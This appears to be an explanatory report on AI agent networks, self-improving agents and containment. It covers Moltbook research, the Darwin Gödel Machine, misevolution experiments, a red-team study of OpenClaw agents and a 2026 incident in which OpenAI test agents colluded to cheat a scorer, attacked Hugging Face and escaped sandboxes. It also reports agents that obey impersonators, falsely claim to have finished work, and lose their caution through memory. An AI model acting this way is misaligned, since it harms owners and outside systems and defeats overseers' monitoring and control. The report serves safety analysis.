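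Some of the most famous Moltbook posts were staged. Platformer reported that many popular screenshots were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* adds that humans had staged a post urging agents to develop a secret language. But agents did write much of the rest. Platformer notes that when the writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent, it produced posts much like the others. It also says that copies of Anthropic's Claude, which runs many of the agents, tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to each other. That probably explains why the subject was so popular on the site.

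Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence on accounts from the timing of their posts. An agent following a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it by hand makes them less even. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced, and the rest unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

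These percentages are rough. Moltbook's routine lets an agent decide at each check whether to post, so its posts could be irregular without human involvement. Li's main evidence for the method is a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the agent's posts. Li's finding about concentration depends less on the timing measure. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the two weeks studied, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

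### Many comments, little conversation

Even where agents were posting on their own, they rarely held conversations. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, followed the site for nine days and found that 55.1% of posts received no comments. Only 4.1% of interacting pairs were reciprocal, with each agent commenting on the other's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who covered the first 40 days, put reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. They also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. beSpacific gives a widely repeated figure, 93%, as the share of posts that received no response, but the study that Li cites for it measured comments that received no reply.

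Zerhoudi and colleagues describe 85.6% of conversations as flat, meaning that no reply received a reply. Their data left out some nested comments, so the true share may be lower. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments and complete records were flat. These discussions were still typically only three levels deep, and larger ones were wider but barely deeper.

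Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reported that the company gave no price and that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join its AI research division. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reported that the site's new terms make owners solely responsible for what their agents do.

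Moltbook still runs, but most of its agents have gone. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number active each week peaked near 124,000 at launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. By early October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with the six months in 2008 after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Reddit's activity grew over that period and many of its users stayed, whereas most Moltbook accounts were active for less than two weeks.

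### Institutions or imitation

Some researchers who studied what the agents wrote saw a society forming. Zhang and colleagues report that within three to five days the agents had developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion. The religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god, and 50 communities dealt with religious themes. Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar conclusions. In one, researchers found that agents had sorted themselves into thematic communities without human direction. In the other, researchers found that about 18% of posts contained language urging others to act but that toxic replies were rare, and took this as a sign that the agents were regulating themselves.

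Activity on Moltbook also follows some of the statistical patterns of human activity. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attract most of the discussion and that interest fades about as fast as it does among people, with a ten-hour-old post getting new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Upvotes increase less with comments than they do on Reddit, since a post with twice as many comments has about 1.7 times as many upvotes on Moltbook and about twice as many on Reddit.

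All of this could happen without the agents influencing one another. A feed that ranks posts by score could concentrate attention by itself, and a model trained on human forums can write a creed without belonging to a religious community. Zhang and colleagues interpret their own findings in much the same way, calling the site's social life an illusion of sociality. They found that 47.3% of its communities died within an hour.

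The surviving communities were only loosely organised by subject. Di Ciocco and colleagues scored how similar in content two communities were when the same accounts used both, with 1 meaning identical. These pairs averaged 0.61 on Reddit and 0.43 on Moltbook, compared with 0.34 and 0.35 for randomly matched communities. A community's subject was therefore only weakly related to which agents chose it. Over the six months, the communities' names also matched their content less and less.

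Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested influence directly. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts lie close together, and then ran two comparisons:

- **Votes.** They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. The movement was no greater than when they shuffled the votes at random.
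- **Contact.** They took the posts an agent had written before and after it commented on somebody else's post, and checked whether the later ones were closer to that post. On average they were not, and the results looked much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Li and colleagues sum this up as "interaction without influence". They also found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day. When they asked on the site who its most influential users were, the agents disagreed and often cited accounts or posts that didn't exist.

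*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites contrasting research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the general habits of their training data, and shifted their content towards whatever attracted upvotes. The drift is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because a model can fall back on its training without learning from its neighbours. The shift towards upvoted content conflicts with those results more directly, but Li and colleagues measured averages over the site's first weeks, and an average near zero could hide a minority of agents that did respond to votes.

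### Why the naming game and Moltbook came out differently

Agents in the naming game converged completely, while agents on Moltbook barely converged. Several differences between the settings could explain this. Each agent in the naming game had to answer a particular partner and lost points if their answers didn't match, whereas an agent on Moltbook can ignore everyone without penalty. The naming game offered ten options, which made a match easy to recognise and repeat, but a Moltbook post can be about anything. All the players in a game also ran on the same model, while Moltbook mixes models, personas and human interference.

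Memory is probably important too. In the naming game, the program showed each agent its last five results and told it to take them into account. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, though Li and colleagues list them as having some. OpenClaw can save notes, so Zerhoudi and colleagues' description may be too strong for some owners' agents. But the Moltbook routine doesn't give an agent a running record of whom it dealt with and how that turned out.

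If incentives and memory are what matter, Moltbook is a poor guide to markets, where agents deal with one another repeatedly and have money at stake. Anthropic's pricing game is a better guide, and the agents in it converged on common prices within a few rounds. Ines has more reason to worry that her agent will pick up habits from the suppliers it bargains with every week than that it will absorb opinions from a forum.

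### What fraternising has changed so far

The clearest influence on Moltbook's agents came from the site's operator. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the instruction files and compared behaviour before and after them. Rate limits and content filters took effect at once. Advice such as upvoting good posts had no visible effect until the operator added it to the routine that agents follow each time they check the site. A redesign of that routine in March halved the number of daily posts. An owner who lets an agent join such a site to learn from other agents is mainly giving the operator a way to instruct it every half hour.

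Other agents' posts affect what an agent writes in reply, and some replies are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of agents' responses to manipulative posts complied, 7.5% were defensive and 17% treated the attack as a philosophical question. An agent that complies once, or discloses a key in a private message, can harm its owner even if its later behaviour is unchanged.

The evidence for lasting change is much thinner. The best direct test found no average effect on the subject or style of agents' later posts. The research that suggests otherwise also covers only what agents publish. Neither examines the notes and instructions that an agent saves on its owner's computer, where a lasting change would be stored. Researchers who collect public posts cannot see those files.

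## How agents change themselves

Researchers who run agents themselves can read the files that people studying Moltbook could not see, and can compare how an agent behaves before and after a change. Their experiments cover changes ranging from a one-line note to a program rewriting its own source code.

### Six depths of change

An agent can change the text it reads, the software around it or, in a few cases, the model itself. Deeper changes need more access and are generally harder to undo.

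| What changes | Who can do it today | How long it lasts | Can somebody reverse it? | Does an earlier safety test still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Any agent that can save text | Until somebody deletes the note | Easily, once somebody notices it | Only if the notes don't affect the behaviour tested |
| Standing instructions | Agents that can edit their own instruction files, such as OpenClaw's | Every session until somebody restores the file | Easily, with a saved copy | No, because the test used different instructions |
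| Skills and tools | Agents that can write or install software | Until removal, and longer in other agents' copies | On the owner's machine, but not elsewhere | Not to anything the new tool does |
| Surrounding code | Mostly research systems that can edit their own source code | Through every later version built on it | Yes, if somebody kept the earlier version | No |
| Model weights | Agents whose operators hold the weights and the hardware to train them | As long as anyone uses that copy of the model | By returning to a saved copy, though removing one learned habit is hard | No |
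| Design of a successor | Research systems, if the successor uses the same model; a new model takes a developer's resources | As long as the successor or its descendants run | Only by stopping all of them | No, the successor needs its own test |

An OpenClaw agent's notes and standing instructions are both text, but the instruction file is part of every session, while an entry in an old daily log affects the agent only if the agent looks it up. A skill is a written procedure that the agent loads for a particular kind of job, and a tool is a program it can run. Ines's agent could change all of these on her laptop, but it could not change its model's weights, because the model runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it.

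A safety test examines one combination of model, instructions and tools, which explains the last column. If a developer tests a model in March and Ines's agent has saved two hundred notes by June, the March results are still accurate for the model with the developer's prompt, but Ines is running a different combination that nobody has tested.

The depth of a change is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A note is the easiest change to reverse, but it is also the easiest to make, and on OpenClaw's default settings nobody has to approve it or even look at it. Retraining a model takes hardware, time and someone's decision to fund it. Reversing a change, whatever its depth, doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Ines can delete the note that let her agent pay small deposits, but that won't get back a deposit it has already paid.

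### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. For real AI systems such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Their program then repeated a loop:

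1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Propose.** The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add to itself.
3. **Rewrite.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
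5. **Archive.** The program keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Any archived agent can become a parent, so the agents form a branching tree. After 80 rounds, the best score on the sampled tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, had risen from the original agent's 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

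All of these gains came from changes to the surrounding code, since the model's weights never changed. For example, the agents gave themselves an editing tool that replaced a specific passage instead of a whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the run. It solved 19% of a larger sample of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

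Branching mattered because the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, one poor edit held back every later version. The archive also has a safety benefit because it records every change and keeps an earlier version to return to. But a flaw in an early agent can pass to its whole branch.

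The experiment ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access, and the agents could not alter the host computer. They could edit their own Python code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The researchers monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They did not use the resulting agents in real software projects.

That result is only partly reassuring, because the program selected agents for their coding scores. An agent that wrote better code but took less care over security would still have counted as an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations.

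### What the 2026 systems can rewrite

This research has since grown quickly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on evolving agents and the software around them. Some make the same loop more efficient, while others let agents rewrite more of the system.

The largest gain in coding came from better evidence about what to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine typically worked from one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) let an agent compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. This raised the Polyglot score of an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, from 50.8% to 93.3%. An earlier method limited to the same number of tests reached 77.9%.

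The starting model was much stronger than the one in the 2025 experiment, so the two gains aren't comparable. The evolved code also helped beyond Polyglot, raising the same model's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that wasn't used to evolve the code. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips. That is expensive for a hobbyist but cheap for a company, and no one needs permission from the model's developer to do it.

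In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for deciding what an agent should improve, and no agent could change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can edit. This allowed self-improvement outside programming, where skill at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting itself. The score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71, though the zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without being told to, the agents also built a memory and a tracker that recorded which changes had helped.

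Those additions helped on a new subject. The researchers took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and applied them to grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the frozen procedures produced agents that scored 0.63, while agents from the original procedure still scored zero. This comes close to an agent learning how to improve itself, but it is weak evidence that such improvement speeds up. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, agents that started with the evolved procedures reached 0.64 and agents that started without them reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

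Other systems change different parts of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so there is no separate stage at which someone could test the new version first. *HELIX* (2026) combines changes to the model and to the code around it in one cycle.

The researchers have mostly prevented agents from changing how they are evaluated. An agent that could edit its own test could raise its score without improving. Hyperagents cannot change how the system scores them, and in the main experiments they could not change how it chose parents, though a preliminary experiment let them do so. Another safeguard is to hide the test. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation it cannot see.

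A small experiment at the bank Santander applied the same idea to a group's decision rules. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six AI modules judge six technical proposals under an AI-designed voting rule. They then allowed one revision of the rule, subject to outside validation and to requirements that no revision could relax. Under the revised rule, the group accepted three proposals instead of two, and the requirements still held. The researchers ran the experiment once and claim only that bounded self-change of this kind is feasible.

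Researchers have also kept their agents isolated. Liu and colleagues ran theirs in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used similar containers. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and that any use outside such containers needs a new safety review. Owners of personal assistants have been less cautious. An OpenClaw agent makes shallower changes to itself, but by default it makes them on an internet-connected computer that holds its owner's files.

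### Losing safety without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harm that arises when an agent improves itself in the ordinary way. They tested for it in memory, tools, workflow and model weights.

The memory experiment used a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts, while its model's weights stay the same. Before it had saved any strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the researchers' requests for harmful code and produced the code for the other 0.6%. After three rounds of routine software repairs, with the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests, produced harmful code for 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining 25%.

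An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds and would have passed a safety test at round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and saved the experience. By round 60 it was behaving far less safely, because it had come to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

The researchers tested tools by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, careless use of that tool could do damage. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks the new situation required.

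An optimising program rearranged the steps in an agent's coding workflow and settled on generating three answers and combining them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though nothing in that design looks dangerous. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which does more harm than a vague one when the request is harmful.

Changes to the weights eroded safety more gradually. Models that trained themselves on coding problems they had invented became less safe as training went on, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

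Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules also helped only partly. It raised refusals to 66.9%, about a quarter of the way back to the original level. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning each new tool for flaws and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

These rates come from 2024 and 2025 models, and in some of the memory experiments the researchers wrote the agent's "past experiences". Newer models may well do better. The results are still a problem for anyone who approves an agent based on one test, because the agents lost their caution through routine work, without anyone trying to corrupt them.

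### Six agents and twenty testers

Ordinary owners' agents also meet people who try to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers used, tested and tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent storage and access to the chat service Discord, and the agents also used email. They could run any command and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

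The researchers let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, which OpenClaw advises owners not to do. They were also looking for single examples of failure, so their eleven case studies show what can go wrong but not how often.

Many of the failures had little to do with self-modification. Agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners, disclosed private emails, and reported finishing work they hadn't done. One agent was asked for a short monitoring job and started background programs with no end point. In another case, an agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret was still in the mailbox.

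Other failures depended on the agents' ability to alter their own state. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already become suspicious of him, it checked his account number and refused him. That suspicion did not carry over to a new private channel. There the agent accepted the name, and he got it to delete its memory and instruction files and take on new instructions.

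A subtler attack used a document outside the agent's machine. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days when the agent should behave unusually. The agent refused about half the time at first, but complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and when the researcher added a list of banned members, it removed people from the server. The link in memory never changed, so an owner checking the memory file for edits would have found none.

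The agents also refused many requests. One refused to broadcast a disguised message that would have told other agents to send out identifying data and spread a false alarm, and it kept refusing through more than a dozen further attempts to persuade it to abandon its limits. Agents declined to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails directly. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the two agents discussed the request, the first warned the second, without being asked to, that it looked like part of a manipulation attempt.

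The second agent announced that it had learned its lesson and would refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files. In another case, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted his name from its memory. It had removed the name from its files, but the name was still in the text of the current session. An agent's account of what it has learned or forgotten is therefore unreliable, and an owner who wants to know how it has changed has to read the files.

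### Tools that agents write for one another

A change that one agent makes to itself can be useful to another. In the same study, an agent that had worked out how to download research papers explained its method to a second agent at a researcher's request. The first instructions failed because the second agent ran into a CAPTCHA, but an alternative link that the first agent suggested worked. Without being prompted, the agent with the planted constitution also sent the link to the document to another agent and explained what the document meant.

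Agents can share more widely by publishing tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, drawn from public repositories of Model Context Protocol servers. Over that period, tools that act on something outside the agent, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads.

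AI helps build a growing number of these tools. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* detected AI assistance in 29% of the servers, and those servers held 38% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the share had risen to 55% by January 2026, though Reid and colleagues cite a figure of 62% from the institute's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 66% of the AI-assisted servers.

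These figures show how tools are made but give little evidence of how independently the agents worked. A person may have asked for the tool, read the code and published it. The count could also be too low. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the full paper behind the institute's research, relies on labelled evidence of AI in a tool's repository, and some developers leave none. Still, an agent that installs one of these tools is changing itself with code that another AI system helped to write and that possibly no person has read.

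Agents are poor at checking such code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time, so most of its failures came from not checking.

### How a change spreads through a population

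Once agents can pass changes to one another, a change can outlast its removal from any one of them. A simple model from the study of infectious disease shows when this happens:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

Here x is the share of agents that carry a change, such as a saved link or a flawed tool. The first term is the rate at which carriers pass the change to agents that lack it, and β measures how readily they do so. The second term is the rate at which carriers lose the change, because an owner deletes it or the agent overwrites it, and γ measures how quickly that happens. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of real agents.

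Suppose β is 0.3 a day and γ is 0.5 a day. While the change is rare, each carrier passes it to an average of 0.3 other agents a day and keeps it for an average of two days. Each carrier therefore passes the change to an average of 0.6 other agents, so each round of carriers is smaller than the last and the change dies out.

If γ is 0.1 a day, a carrier keeps the change for ten days and passes it to three others. The change spreads, but the spread slows as carriers meet more agents that already have it. The share stays constant when dx/dt is zero, at x = 1 − γ/β, or two thirds of all agents. At that level one agent in three lacks the change, so a carrier passes it to one new agent before losing it. Starting from 1% of agents, the change would reach a third of them in about three weeks.

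The change disappears only if γ is larger than β. Doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the final share from two thirds to one third, but the change would keep circulating indefinitely. If Ines cleaned her agent's files, the agent could pick up the change again from the next carrier it met. A company that governs every agent can search all their files on the same day and raise γ far above β. On the open internet, γ depends on thousands of owners, many of whom never open the files.

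The model is highly simplified. It assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, whereas on Moltbook the operator could reach every agent at once through the instruction file. It leaves out chance, which can end an outbreak with only a few carriers, and it treats the change as fixed, although agents may reword what they pass on. It also assumes that one contact can be enough, while in the naming game an agent might need several encounters with a new convention before switching for good. Finally, it holds the number of agents constant, which rules out agents that copy themselves, one of the concerns Reid and colleagues list.

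The most serious simplification is using a single β for every change and every agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to pass on a message that looked like an attack, so β for that message was close to zero. But an agent shared the link to the constitution, which looked like a set of house rules, without being asked. If this pattern holds generally, agents will mostly stop changes that look dangerous and pass on those that look useful, including those with harms that neither agent can see.

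## Whether closed environments hold

A company that governs every agent can search all their files on the same day, but only while the agents stay on machines it controls. Long before Moltbook or OpenClaw existed, researchers asked whether a capable AI would stay where its developers put it, relying mostly on thought experiments and proofs. In July 2026, a failure at OpenAI gave them a large real-world case.

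### Isolation and usefulness

One early proposal was to build an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls this an "Oracle AI" and finds that even this narrow design would be hard to control. An answer affects the world once somebody acts on it. If an investor followed an Oracle's advice, the Oracle would have influenced where her money went without having access to her bank account. A very capable Oracle might also persuade its operators to give it more access. They could limit its influence by asking only trivial questions, but then they would have little reason to build it.

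In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) looked at the testing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, when developers don't yet know what it can do. Developers would test the system to find out whether it was dangerous, but the test itself would be dangerous if the system could find security flaws in its test environment. Their example is an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code on the console. An AI could do the same and then look for flaws in the computer running the game, because each step allows a higher score. It would end up outside its test environment even though escape was never its goal.

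Babcock and colleagues listed the requirements for an AI container. It should have no unintended channels in or out, prevent separate tests from communicating with each other, and run automatic checks that shut the AI down if something goes wrong and that the AI cannot remove. In 2026, OpenAI's containment failed on each of these points. The list also includes trustworthy logs, repeatable runs and a way to restore the hardware afterwards. No software available in 2016 met all the requirements, and they recommended several overlapping barriers so that one flaw would not be enough for an escape.

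Better containment usually takes more effort or makes the AI less useful. Putting the off switch within reach takes almost no effort. Restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would make it much harder for the AI to persuade someone to release it, but would also make it much less useful and harder to study. Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the AI or its development, and "heavy" if it severely hinders them. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that can improve themselves.

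*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes even heavy containment as a temporary tool for developing AI that is safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value.

### A proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues went further in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), arguing that containment is impossible in principle. Their argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever.

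Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halts could. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary that reads the text of any program, uses Halts to check whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. Contrary runs forever if Halts returns yes and stops if Halts returns no. When Contrary reads its own text, it stops exactly when Halts returns no, so any version of Halts gets at least one case wrong.

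Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm:

1. Suppose there is a program Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I.
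5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

For example, suppose T checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To determine whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question that somebody could turn into a program.

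The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They require a gatekeeper, which decides which programs may run, to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A gatekeeper that only has to block harmful programs is easy to build, because it can refuse everything. A more useful one can allow the programs it can verify as harmless and refuse the rest, including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because an algorithm can still solve it for some inputs, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, also notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

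A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision and never allows a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones, however well it is engineered. If it refused only harmful programs, it would be the program Harm, which cannot exist. The theorem is a precise version of the trade-off between isolation and usefulness.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a cautious gatekeeper would refuse too much. Engineers can prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, are safe, but a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This objection is serious for such a system but matters much less for Ines's agent, because software can limit the agent to a few actions, such as booking a table with a deposit under $50, without working out everything the model might write.

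Containing a program also doesn't require predicting what it will do. Step 2 of the proof relies on an isolated program being harmless. If HaltHarm runs where its harmful action has no effect, nobody needs to know whether T stops. Similarly, an owner who shuts down every program after an hour doesn't need to know which would have run forever. The difficulty is building isolation that works, and computability theory can't settle whether a particular company has done that.

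### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had to obtain a "flag", a secret code that proves success. On 8 July, one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 used it over the following days to help one another cheat. No one at OpenAI had approved the board, unlike the forum that Anthropic gave its agents for finding software flaws.

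The cheating led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which about 700 of the agents took part. These figures come from an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face itself counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later said that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

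The investigators read the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym scored them, so that they could trick the scorer. Before the investigation, The Decoder had reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Some did want solutions to particular tasks, and others were after shared infrastructure or login details. Many of the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. Some recruited other agents to end their own runs early so that the group could learn more about the scoring.

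This was collusion, since the agents worked together against the purpose of their owner's test. But Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. As in the Mario example, a score was enough reason to leave the test environment. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives accurately.

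The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they depended on the company for their evidence, about 1,300 transcripts. Almost all of these came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI later said at a security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, and that a compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these events, nor did it assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the company's planned fixes would be enough. It is therefore good evidence of how agents cooperated during one week, but not of how often such cooperation happens or what in their training caused it.

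The slow discovery may be the most worrying part. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Other laboratories have had similar failures. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations run by the security firm Irregular.

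### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The reasons included the July incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

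The August changes included stronger isolation and much broader monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, so some runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

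OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, since a cluster also does work that the estimate doesn't cover. OpenAI also reported that stronger security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In Babcock and colleagues' terms, the company had moved to medium containment.

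The new arrangements soon failed to stop an agent promptly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after its first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for serious cases.

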